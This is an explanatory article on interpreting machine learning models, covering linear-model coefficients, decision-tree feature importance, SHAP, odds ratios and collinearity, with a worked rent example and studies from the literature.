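# Explaining linear models by their coefficients and tree models by loss-based feature importance

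## Linear models, tree models and what it means to explain them

Linear models and tree models both predict one quantity from several others, such as the rent of a flat from its size and age. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. A tree model sorts cases through a series of yes/no questions. Both are common where data come in tables, as in lending, medicine and genetics, and people who rely on such a model usually want to know how it uses its inputs. The standard explanation of a linear model is its list of coefficients. For a tree model, it is a list of importance scores, which measure how much each input reduced the model's error during training.

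*Introduction*, the opening chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, traces linear regression back to the beginning of the 19th century. Statisticians wanted to draw conclusions about the world from their models, so they kept the models simple enough for each coefficient to express the effect of one input. Machine learning researchers put prediction first and produced more complicated models, though some came with a way to explain them. The random forest, a tree model that Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, had a built-in measure of feature importance.

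### Six flats and a loss

Suppose a letting agent has these records (the figures are invented):

| Flat | Floor area (m²) | Age (years) | Monthly rent (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 660 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 540 |
| C | 60 | 10 | 870 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 750 |
| E | 80 | 10 | 1,140 |
| F | 80 | 50 | 1,020 |

Floor area and age are the features, the named inputs to a model. Rent is the target, the quantity the model has to predict. A model is a rule that turns the feature values in one row into a prediction. Training adjusts the rule until its predictions come close to the target in rows where the target is already known.

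Training needs a number for how wrong the predictions are, and that number is the loss. For a numerical target such as rent the usual choice is squared loss: subtract the prediction from the target, square the difference, and average over the rows. Squaring makes big misses count for a lot. In a worked example in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, five predictions miss by 1, 1, 3, 2 and 1. The squares add up to 16, and the single miss of 3 supplies 9 of that. On the flats, the crudest possible model predicts the average rent of €830 every time, and its loss is 42,200. (The unit is squared euros, so the figure is mainly good for comparing models.)

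### The linear model

A linear model has the form

prediction = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x's are the feature values, the w's are the coefficients (also called weights) and b is a constant that the model adds for every row. Training picks b and the w's. For the six flats, the choice with the lowest squared loss is

rent = 200 + 12 × floor area − 3 × age

For flat A this gives 200 + 480 − 30 = €650, while the actual rent is €660. The formula is off by €10 for four of the flats and by €20 for the other two, so the loss is (4 × 100 + 2 × 400) / 6 = 200. No other choice of the three numbers gives a lower loss on this table.

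When the target is a yes/no outcome, such as whether a patient died, the usual linear model is logistic regression. It computes the same kind of weighted sum, then converts the sum into a probability.

### The decision tree, and what people do with many of them

A decision tree is a sequence of yes/no questions, each of which compares one feature with a threshold. Every path through the questions ends in a leaf, which gives the prediction. Breiman and colleagues published the classic training algorithm, CART (Classification and Regression Trees), in 1984, and *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* (Scornet, 2020) describes it in detail. CART tries the available features and thresholds, keeps the split that lowers the squared error most, and repeats the search in each of the two resulting groups until the groups are small enough. Each leaf predicts the average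 target of its training rows.

On the flats, a first split on age at 30 years would bring the loss down from 42,200 to 38,600. A split on floor area at 50 m² would bring it to 15,750, and one at 70 m² brings it to 10,950, so the tree starts with the last of these. With a limit of two questions per flat, the finished tree looks like this:

- Is the floor area above 70 m²?
  - Yes. Is the flat older than 30 years? If yes, €1,020; if no, €1,140.
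  - No. Is the floor area above 50 m²? If yes, €810; if no, €600.

The tree's loss is 2,400. The linear model does better here because the tree is limited to two questions, which leaves none about age for the four smaller flats, and it misses each of them by €60. A third question, about age, would reduce the tree's loss on this table to zero. In tree models, a feature's importance score is the total fall in loss from questions about that feature.

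A tree's prediction stays constant between two thresholds and then jumps, which is why *Decision Trees*, a manual page for the software library scikit-learn, describes a tree as a piecewise constant approximation.

For another flat of 65 m² that is 20 years old, the linear model predicts 200 + 780 − 60 = €920. The tree predicts €810, the average for flats C and D.

A single tree is unstable. Scornet notes that a slight change to one training row can alter the tree's whole structure. A random forest deals with this by averaging the predictions of many trees, typically several hundred. The algorithm trains each tree on its own random draw of rows, and at each split it chooses among only a few randomly chosen features.

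Gradient boosting also combines many trees, but it builds them one after another, whereas the trees of a forest can grow in parallel (Fokoué, 2025, *No Intelligence Without Statistics*). For the flats, boosting could start by predicting the average of €830 and train a small tree on the remaining errors. A tree with one split at 70 m² would add €250 to the predictions for the large flats and subtract €125 from the others. In practice, the algorithm applies only a fraction of each correction, then trains the next tree on the remaining error.

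### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as why the model predicted €920 for one particular flat, while a global explanation describes how the model treats flats in general. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) make the same distinction in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* and add that some methods provide both.

With a linear model, it is easy to go from a local explanation to a global one. The local explanation for the new flat is the sum of a starting value of 200, 780 for floor area and −60 for age. The coefficients behind these amounts, 12 for floor area and −3 for age, are the same for every flat, so they also describe the model as a whole.

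For the tree, the local and global explanations differ even on six rows. The local explanation of the €810 prediction is the route to its leaf: the area is not above 70 m², but it is above 50 m². This route doesn't test age, so the prediction would be the same if the flat were a century old. Age matters to the tree as a whole, though, because it separates the €1,140 leaf from the €1,020 leaf. A global statement that the tree uses age is therefore true, but it would mislead the owner of the 65 m² flat.

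Conversely, a model's behaviour can be simpler over a small range than overall. *Scope of Interpretability*, from an older edition of Molnar's book, gives the example of a 100 m² flat. Value may not rise in a straight line with size across the whole market, but a straight line may fit well between 90 and 110 m².

How much a person can read directly from a model depends on its size. *Methods Overview*, another chapter of the book, reserves the phrase "entirely interpretable" for the simplest models, such as very short trees or linear models with very few coefficients. The flats tree qualifies, but a forest of several hundred full-grown trees does not, so people use one importance score per feature instead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes three terms that much of the literature mixes up. Interpretability is how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour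 from its structure alone. Explanation is a broad category that includes attribution as well as examples and rules. Attribution is the narrow task of dividing one prediction among the features, as in the 780 and the −60 above.

### The model or the world

An explanation can also describe either how the model calculates a prediction from the features, or the data and the part of the world they came from. "The formula takes off €3 for each year of age" is about the model, and anyone can check it by reading the formula, whereas "Rents fall by €3 for each year of age" is about the housing market. *Methods Overview* points out that moving from the first statement to the second requires assuming that the structure of the model reflects the world, and that assumption needs its own argument.

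*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. One system learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. A logistic regression learned the same pattern and gave asthma a negative coefficient.

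The records did show this pattern. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The negative coefficient therefore describes the model correctly, since entering "asthma" lowers the predicted risk, and it also matches what happened to the patients in the records. But the hospitals needed to know how much danger an asthmatic patient would be in without that treatment, and the coefficient has the wrong sign for that purpose. Asthmatic patients are at much higher risk if they stay out of hospital, so a hospital that relied on the coefficient would have sent home people who badly needed to be admitted.

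The training had worked correctly, but the data held no information about what happens to asthmatic patients who get ordinary care. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 patients from one of the project's datasets and found the asthma effect again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the team suspected that early and aggressive care was again the reason. Such effects are easy to find and edit in a readable model. The original project's researchers had more accurate neural networks but decided against using them on patients, because nobody could tell what other patterns like this they contained.

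Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, gave the two aims the names that many researchers now use. Their example is the reverse of the asthma case, because a score of zero is right about the model but wrong about the data. They trained a linear model on health survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model received age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). They then computed two versions of SHAP values, which divide one prediction among the features. Both versions use the model's average prediction when only some facts about a person are known.

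The version that is true to the model fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. BMI then scores exactly zero because it is not an input to the model. The version that is true to the data fills in the unknown features based on their correlations with the known ones. BMI then scores above zero because it helps predict waist circumference, which is an input to the model.

Chen and colleagues argue that which version to use depends on what the explanation is for. A rejected loan applicant wants to know which inputs to change to get a different result from one particular model. On data from a peer-to-peer lender, they ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of score and reset the features to their average values one at a time. Resetting them in the order given by the ranking that was true to the model lowered the predicted risk of default far more. This result almost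 follows from arithmetic, because for a linear model those scores measure exactly how much each reset will change the output. The more informative test used gene measurements from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, so they knew the right answer, and the ranking that was true to the data recovered more of the 40.

*ExplainerPFN* (2026) addresses the case where an analyst has a table of data and a model's predictions but cannot run the model. The analyst then cannot choose explanations that are true to the model.

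An explanation can be true to the data and still be wrong about causes, as with the asthma records. Most attribution methods measure association, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and their results predict the effect of changing a feature in the world only under assumptions that authors rarely state.

### A large language model in outline

A large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, also turns an input into a prediction, but its input is text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "unfurnished" might become "un", "furn" and "ished". The model looks up a long list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists from the old ones, mixing in information from earlier tokens through a step called attention, which Fokoué describes as a weighted average whose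 weights depend on the text. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. They change with each input, whereas training sets the model's own weights once and they then stay the same for every text. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Following "The rent is due on the first of the", the token "month" might get 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 spread over all the others. The training loss for that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9 and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. To write text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again.

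## What a coefficient says about a prediction

A coefficient is the amount by which a linear model's prediction changes when one feature rises by one unit and the other features stay the same. In the rent formula for the six flats, 200 + 12 × floor area − 3 × age, the coefficient of age is −3. If two flats have the same floor area and one is ten years older, the formula predicts a rent €30 lower for the older flat, because only the age term differs.

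Holding the other features fixed can reverse the sign of a feature's relationship with the target. The example in scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* predicts hourly wages using a 1985 survey of 534 people. Wages in the survey tend to rise with age, but age has a negative coefficient. Older people in the survey also have more work experience, which the upward trend doesn't account for. The coefficient compares people of different ages who have the same experience, education and values for every other feature in the model.

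Hardly any two people differ in age but match in both education and experience. In the five rows that scikit-learn prints from the survey, experience equals age minus years of education minus six, so nobody in those rows could be a year older without another year of school or work. The age coefficient still describes the formula correctly, but a real person could hardly undergo the change it describes.

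*On relationship between regression models and interpretation of multiple regression coefficients* (Varaksin and Panov, 2012) shows that a feature's coefficient in a linear model equals the slope of the target on the part of that feature that the other features do not linearly predict. In the paper's data from 19 boroughs of St Petersburg, the coefficient of carbon monoxide was 579 cases of illness per 1,000 adults for each unit when it was the only feature. Adding nitrogen dioxide to the model reduced the coefficient to 390, which is the slope of illness on the part of carbon monoxide that nitrogen dioxide does not linearly predict.

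This complication doesn't arise with the six flats because every age occurs with every floor area, so a model trained on floor area alone has the same coefficient, 12.

### Splitting one prediction into terms

The terms for the 65 m², 20-year-old flat, 780 for floor area and −60 for age, make a comparison with zero, so the 780 is the difference from a flat with no floor area at all. A comparison with the average flat is more useful, and it takes one subtraction to get there. Write x̄ for the mean of a feature. The average prediction is then b + w₁x̄₁ + … + wₙx̄ₙ, and subtracting it from a single prediction leaves

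prediction − average prediction = w₁(x₁ − x̄₁) + … + wₙ(xₙ − x̄ₙ)

The six flats have an average floor area of 60 m², an average age of 30 years and an average predicted rent of €830. For the new flat, floor area contributes 12 × (65 − 60) = €60 and age contributes −3 × (20 − 30) = €30. The average rent and the two contributions add up to exactly the new flat's predicted rent, 830 + 60 + 30 = €920.

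Age now has a positive term, whereas before it had −60. Both are correct. The flat is cheaper than a brand-new one of the same size and dearer than a 30-year-old one. If the agent compared it with a set of flats that were 10 years old on average, the age term would be −€30, although the model and the prediction would be the same as before. So the terms mean little unless the explanation also names the group that supplied the averages. (For a linear model, these terms are also the SHAP values in the version that is true to the model.)

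The split above shows a rejected mortgage applicant what made the application weak. The coefficients are the same for every applicant, but the distances from the mean are the applicant's own, and the terms add up exactly to the gap between this applicant's score and the average score. Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, argue that linear models do not deserve their reputation for being easy to understand, partly because a coefficient averages over all cases and so cannot explain an individual rejection. That complaint fails when the prediction is split this way, but some of their other complaints are stronger, including the one about units.

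### Why raw coefficients cannot be ranked

In the rent formula, floor area has a coefficient of 12 euros per square metre and age has −3 euros per year. Because the units differ, these numbers don't show that floor area matters four times as much as age. If the agent records floor area in square feet, its coefficient drops to 1.11, which makes age appear to matter more, but every prediction stays the same. Similarly, €50 per metre of ceiling height and €0.50 per centimetre are the same coefficient in two units.

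The usual repair is to measure each feature in standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how far a feature's values typically lie from their mean, and in the six flats it is 16.3 m² for floor area and 20 years for age. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation gives the standardised coefficients:

floor area: 12 × 16.3 = 196

age: −3 × 20 = −60

Increasing floor area by one standard deviation therefore adds €196 to the prediction, and increasing age by one standard deviation subtracts €60. Measuring floor area in square feet gives the same €196, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor as the coefficient shrinks.

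In the wage model, the largest raw coefficient belongs to the column for people who are not in a union. After scikit-learn's example multiplies each coefficient by the standard deviation of its column, age, experience and education have the most influence. The table shows this calculation with standard deviations for all 534 people. The products in scikit-learn's example differ slightly because they use only the training rows.

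| Feature | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in a union | −0.117 | 0.38 | −0.045 |
| Education (years) | 0.055 | 2.6 | 0.143 |
| Experience (years) | 0.035 | 12.4 | 0.433 |
| Age (years) | −0.031 | 11.7 | −0.362 |

A year of education changes the prediction less than union membership does, but people differ by many years of education, while the union column can only move from 0 to 1. (The figures for age and experience are shakier than they look, because the two features are strongly correlated.)

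The model in this tutorial predicts the base-10 logarithm of the hourly wage. An extra year of education adds 0.0547 to that logarithm, which multiplies the predicted wage by 10 to the power of 0.0547, or about 1.13. That is a raise of about 13%, or a little over a dollar for someone at $8 an hour. The tutorial mistakenly gives the coefficients in dollars per hour, which would make the raise only about five cents.

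Salih and Wang point out that standardising removes the coefficient's unit, so a reader can no longer see how much one more unit of the feature would change the prediction. A landlord who wants to know what an extension of 5 m² would add to the rent can work it out from the original coefficient of 12, but would also need the feature's standard deviation to work it out from the standardised coefficient of 196.

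A standardised coefficient also depends on the feature's spread in the table as well as on the formula. Suppose a second agent uses the same rent formula in a district where the standard deviation of floor area is only 5 m². The standardised coefficient of floor area there is 60, the same as that of age, although both agents would quote the same rent for any given flat. A yes/no feature likewise gets a smaller standardised coefficient when it is rare. If a sea view adds €300 to the predicted rent, its standardised coefficient is 150 when half the flats have one and 30 when one in a hundred does. This is a fair measure of how much sea views contribute to the variation in predicted rents, but a sea view adds €300 to a flat's predicted rent in both cases.

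### Categories, curves and interactions

Some features are categories, such as a flat's district. If the districts were numbered 1, 2 and 3, moving from the first to the second would have to change the prediction by the same amount as moving from the second to the third. The standard solution is dummy coding, which gives every category except one, the reference level, its own column, with a 1 for the flats in that category and a 0 for the rest.

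Suppose the districts are North, Centre and South, with North as the reference level, and the coefficients are 150 for Centre and −40 for South. A flat in the Centre then has a predicted rent €150 higher than a flat in the North with the same floor area and age. If the analyst makes Centre the reference level instead, the coefficients become −150 for North and −190 for South, the constant rises by 150, and all the predictions stay the same. Changing the reference level changes each district's coefficient but not the differences between districts.

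The wage model has a column for every category of each feature with three or more categories, because scikit-learn dropped a column only for the yes/no features. Without a reference level, the data alone do not determine the coefficients. For example, adding 0.01 to all six occupation coefficients and subtracting 0.01 from the constant would not change the predictions. A very small penalty on large coefficients determines their values and makes the coefficients within each of these features add up to almost exactly zero. The coefficient for clerical jobs is 0.00004, which means that it is close to the average of the six occupation coefficients, not that a clerical job makes no difference to the predicted wage. The gap between the coefficients for management (0.091) and service jobs (−0.091) does have a clear meaning, since it corresponds to a predicted wage about 52% higher for the manager.

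A linear model also assumes that each extra unit of a feature has the same effect. Salih and Wang give the example of hotel bookings in a European city, which rise with the temperature up to a point and then fall, so no single coefficient can describe them. An analyst can add the square of the temperature as another feature. A formula with the terms 40 × temperature − 0.8 × temperature² peaks at 25 degrees. But the 40 is no longer the effect of one extra degree, because the squared term changes whenever the temperature does. Going from 10 to 11 degrees adds about 23 bookings, while going from 30 to 31 removes about 9.

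An interaction is a case where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Linear models can represent it with a column that contains the product of the two. Suppose the formula in another town is

rent = 110 + 13.5 × floor area + 0 × age − 0.05 × floor area × age

The coefficient of age is zero, yet each year takes €2 off the rent of a 40 m² flat and €4 off that of an 80 m² flat. The zero is the effect of age on a flat with no floor area. If the average flat here is also 60 m² and 30 years old, subtracting the means first gives the same model in a form that is easier to read:

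rent = 830 + 12 × (floor area − 60) − 3 × (age − 30) − 0.05 × (floor area − 60) × (age − 30)

Now the −3 is the effect of an extra year of age on a flat of average size. For the 65 m² flat that is 20 years old, the terms are 60 for floor area, 30 for age and 2.50 for the product. The €2.50 arises only because the flat is both larger and newer than average, so there is no reason to credit it to one feature rather than the other. Any method that divides the whole prediction between the two features, such as SHAP, needs an extra rule for that part.

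### Odds in logistic regression

In logistic regression, the weighted sum is the natural logarithm of the odds, and the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

A probability of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, and a probability of 0.9 to odds of 9. Because the sum is a logarithm, adding a coefficient w to it multiplies the odds by e to the power of w, where e is about 2.718. This factor is the odds ratio. For a coefficient of 0.7 it is about 2.01, whatever the starting point, but the effect on the probability varies a great deal:

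| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.01 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 18.1 | 0.95 |

The person who started at 0.50 gains the most, 17 percentage points. Doubling the odds is therefore not the same as doubling the probability. The two are nearly equal at 0.01, but at 0.50 doubling the odds raises the probability by only a third.

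A logistic regression prediction also splits exactly into its terms in log-odds, but not in probabilities. For example, if someone starts at a probability of 0.50 and two features each add 0.7 to the log-odds, the first feature counted raises the probability to 0.67 and the second raises it to 0.80. The first is assigned 17 percentage points and the second 13, even though their terms are equal.

In logistic regression, the log-odds of surviving are the log-odds of dying with the opposite sign, so a term that adds 0.7 to one subtracts 0.7 from the other. Salih and Wang also object that logistic regression does not show how much each feature contributes to each of the two outcomes, but the same terms give both contributions.

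### An odds ratio that changes when groups are pooled

Odds ratios have another property that surprises people who are used to ordinary linear models. Suppose 400 people sit an exam. Half are beginners and half are experienced, and half of each group has taken a course.

| Group | Passed without the course | Passed with the course | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 9 |
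| Experienced | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 9 |
| Everyone | 60 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 5.4 |

The course raises the odds from 1/9 to 1 for beginners and from 1 to 9 for experienced people, so the odds ratio is 9 in both groups. But when the groups are pooled, the odds rise from 3/7 to 7/3, and the ratio is 49/9, or about 5.4.

Confounding, in which a third factor affects both who takes the course and who passes, cannot explain the difference, because beginners and experienced people took the course equally often. The course also raises the pass rate by 40 percentage points in each group and overall, and only the odds ratio shifts. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility, which means that the measure for the whole population is not a weighted average of the measures for its groups. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) stresses that confounding and non-collapsibility can each occur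 without the other.

This happens because an odds ratio changes probabilities along a curve, so applying it to an average probability gives a different result from applying it to each probability and then averaging. An odds ratio of 9 turns a probability p into 9p / (1 + 8p). It takes the beginners from 0.1 to 0.5 and the experienced people from 0.5 to 0.9, so the average rises from 0.3 to 0.7. Applied directly to the average of 0.3, it would give 0.79. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020) explain the effect this way in *Making apples from oranges* and trace the curve to the requirement that logistic regression's predictions stay between 0 and 1.

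In their own, much more extreme example, the outcome depends heavily on a background trait, and a treatment has an odds ratio of 10 at every value of that trait but only about 1.6 over the whole population. Most people in this example are nearly certain either to have the outcome or not to have it, so the treatment can barely change their probability. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) shows that the gap between the odds ratio within groups and the overall odds ratio widens as the groups' starting probabilities move apart. If the beginners in the exam example started at 0.01 and the experienced people at 0.90, an odds ratio of 9 in each group would shrink to about 1.4 overall.

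How much this matters in practice is debatable. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, observes that most published examples are extreme, with an outcome that happens to more than half of the people in at least one group. In his example of 40,000 people, 22.5% fall ill. The odds ratio is 2.67 for men and 2.25 for women, and the overall odds ratio is 2.43 before adjusting for sex and 2.50 after. The difference is trivial for rare diseases, but predictive models often deal with common outcomes, and then it is worth checking.

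A logistic regression on the exam data gives the course a coefficient of 2.20 (the logarithm of 9) when it includes a column for experience, and 1.69 when it does not. Both coefficients are correct. The 2.20 compares people with the same level of experience, and the 1.69 compares everyone who took the course with everyone who did not. An analyst comparing the two models might mistake the difference for bias in the smaller one.

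### What people can do with a transparent model

Whether a person can use this arithmetic is a separate question. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two properties that people tend to conflate when they call a linear model interpretable. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from the inputs and coefficients in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part, including each input, has an intuitive meaning.

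The rent formula has both properties, but a linear model can lose either one. If it had 5,000 features such as "has a balcony", every coefficient would still make sense, but nobody could work out a prediction by hand. A model with only three features would be easy to add up, but its coefficients would mean very little if those features were scores that another program computed from photographs. Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature. A very large linear model or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a small neural network. He adds that linear models often need heavily processed features to match the accuracy of neural networks, and they lose decomposability as a result.

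Researchers still use these categories. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its models into them and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep the trees simulatable.

Lipton also warns that a coefficient can seem intuitive and still be fragile. The association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

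Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested what people do with a transparent linear model. They ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants, none of whom needed any expertise. The task was to estimate the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from this model:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

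The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. One group saw the two-feature model with its coefficients, and another saw it as a black box, with only the inputs and the prediction. Two more groups saw an eight-feature model, again with or without the coefficients, and the fifth had no model. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions agreed, with one exception. Any difference between the groups with a model therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

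After ten practice apartments, participants worked through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing their model's predictions, so in Lipton's terms they could simulate it. But they did not follow it more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, even though they would have done better if they had. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model did better than those without one, and the model alone did better still.

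The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether participants would notice a bad prediction. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, a combination that the researchers made up. The formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this inflated prediction than those with a black box, even though the coefficients should have made the mistake easier to spot.

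The other trap was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. This apartment was the exception, because the eight-feature model predicted about $90,000 less. The groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the prediction, but people who saw coefficients made larger errors about the price, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

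In a second experiment with 750 new participants, the researchers divided the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people. The results were much the same. In both experiments, users of the eight-feature model with visible coefficients were the worst at guessing its predictions for ordinary apartments, strayed furthest from those predictions and made the largest errors about the price. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

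The harm from transparency did not appear in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model and could then revise their estimates. Seeing the coefficients made no significant difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes. The researchers suspected that a screen full of coefficients distracts people from an apartment's odd layout, and that people who had already studied the apartment on their own were more likely to notice it.

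The fourth experiment tested this idea on 800 people, all with the two-feature model. Half of them saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients corrected the predictions less than those with a black box, as before. With the warning, the difference was no longer significant. This fits the explanation that the coefficients draw attention away from the apartment, but does not prove it. Participants who saw the warning were told what was wrong and asked to take it into account, and such a strong hint could remove a difference that had another cause.

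Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that they studied only one model, one task and laypeople. Data scientists might do better. The researchers, for example, could design the traps because they had read the coefficient of $350,000 and seen how it would affect the prediction for a small apartment with too many bathrooms. They were looking for a weakness in the model, while the participants had to judge one apartment at a time.

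In the eight-feature model, the coefficient for the total number of rooms was negative because that number was correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers think some participants may have taken the negative coefficient for a mistake.

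## Correlated features and unstable coefficients

Features are collinear when they have a strong linear correlation, as the room counts in the apartment model do. Collinearity makes the estimate of each coefficient less precise, and in bad cases even the sign depends on which rows happen to be in the table.

The coefficients of age and experience are unstable in the wage model. The scikit-learn example refits the model 25 times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the 534 people. In some refits experience gets a positive coefficient and age a negative one, and in others the signs are reversed. When age is removed from the model, the coefficient of experience varies much less.

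If two features nearly always move together, few or no rows in the table differ in one and match in the other, so each feature's coefficient depends on the small part of that feature's variation that the other doesn't share.

### Floor area and volume

Suppose an agent records the floor area, volume and rent of 200 flats. Most ceilings are about the same height, so area and volume are strongly correlated, with correlation ρ. The agent measures both features in standard deviations and the rent in hundreds of euros. Suppose each additional standard deviation of either feature adds €100 to the rent, so both true coefficients are 1. Everything else that affects the rent adds noise with a standard deviation of €100, so σ = 1.

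As Varaksin and Panov showed, the coefficient of area is the slope of rent on the part of area that volume does not linearly predict. Area has a variance of 1, of which volume predicts ρ², so this part has a variance of 1 − ρ². The slope on a single feature varies from sample to sample with a variance of σ² divided by the number of rows, n, and by the variance of the feature. Therefore

variance of the coefficient = σ² / (n(1 − ρ²))

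The factor 1 / (1 − ρ²) is the variance inflation factor, or VIF. It is 1 when the features are uncorrelated and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The coefficient's standard error is the square root of its variance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the estimate.

| Correlation ρ | VIF | Standard error of each coefficient | Standard error of their sum | Standard error of their difference |
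|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

At a correlation of 0.99, one sample of 200 flats might give coefficients of 1.5 for area and 0.5 for volume, and the next might give 0.4 and 1.6. In about one in 22 samples, one of the coefficients is negative, although both true values are 1. The agent would need about 10,000 flats to reduce the standard error to 0.07 again.

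The sum of the coefficients stays close to 2 throughout, because an error in one almost cancels the error in the other. The variance of the sum is 2σ² / (n(1 + ρ)), and that of the difference is 2σ² / (n(1 − ρ)). The sum is how much the predicted rent rises when area and volume both go up by one standard deviation, which is how flats usually differ. A model can therefore predict well even though its separate coefficients are unreliable. The two samples above lead to almost the same predictions for ordinary flats. Their predictions would differ much only for a flat with a large area and a small volume, whose ceilings would be lower than any in the table.

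With more than two features, R² replaces ρ² in the formula, where R² is the share of the feature's variance that a linear regression on all the other features explains. A common rule of thumb is that a VIF above 10 indicates severe collinearity.

### Many correlated features

*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to any number of features using the eigenmodes of the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between every pair of features. An eigenmode is a weighted combination of the features that is uncorrelated with the other eigenmodes. Its eigenvalue, λ, is the variance of that combination across the rows. For area and volume, the eigenmodes are their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, and the eigenvalues are 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ respectively.

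When the target is also in standard deviations, the coefficients with the lowest squared loss are

w = Σ (1/λₖ)(uₖ · r) uₖ

where r lists the correlation of each feature with the target and uₖ lists the weights in mode k. The division by λₖ causes the trouble, because it turns a faint relationship between a low-variance mode and the target into large coefficients. Suppose that volume has a correlation of 0.60 with rent, area has one of 0.58, and ρ is 0.99. The coefficients are then

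volume: (0.60 + 0.58) / (2 × 1.99) + (0.60 − 0.58) / (2 × 0.01) = 0.30 + 1.00 = 1.30

area: 0.30 − 1.00 = −0.70

Both features have nearly equal positive correlations with rent, yet their coefficients have opposite signs. If both correlations were 0.59, both coefficients would be 0.30.

Sharma and colleagues looked for this pattern in two physics datasets. The first has 21,263 superconducting materials, and the target is the temperature below which a material loses its electrical resistance. Its 81 features are the number of chemical elements in the material and ten summaries, such as the mean and range, of each of eight properties of those elements. The second has 40,000 particles from a simulated glass-forming liquid, and the target is how far a particle moves. Its 60 features are six measures of the particle's surroundings, each averaged over ten distances.

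The researchers fitted linear models to 500 random resamples of each dataset. With ten rows per feature, the spread of a coefficient across resamples often equaled or exceeded its average value. With 200 rows per feature, the spread shrank considerably, but the averages hardly moved, and similar features still had coefficients with alternating signs. For example, the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic masses are strongly correlated with each other and correlate with the target in the same direction, but their coefficients had opposite signs. Overfitting cannot explain this, because the model accounted for 73.8% of the target's variance on the training rows and 73.5% on new ones.

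The eigenmodes explain this. When two features are nearly the same, their difference has small variance, so a mode with a small eigenvalue tends to give them opposite signs. For a sequence of features, such as one quantity averaged over ten neighbouring distances, Sharma and colleagues approximate the correlation as falling by a constant factor with each step. The modes are then waves along the sequence, and those with smaller eigenvalues change sign more often.

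The same analysis shows why unstable coefficients do not make the predictions worse. Moving the coefficients one unit from their best values along a mode raises the average squared training error by that mode's eigenvalue. In the superconductor data, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.00005, compared with an error of 1 from always predicting the average.

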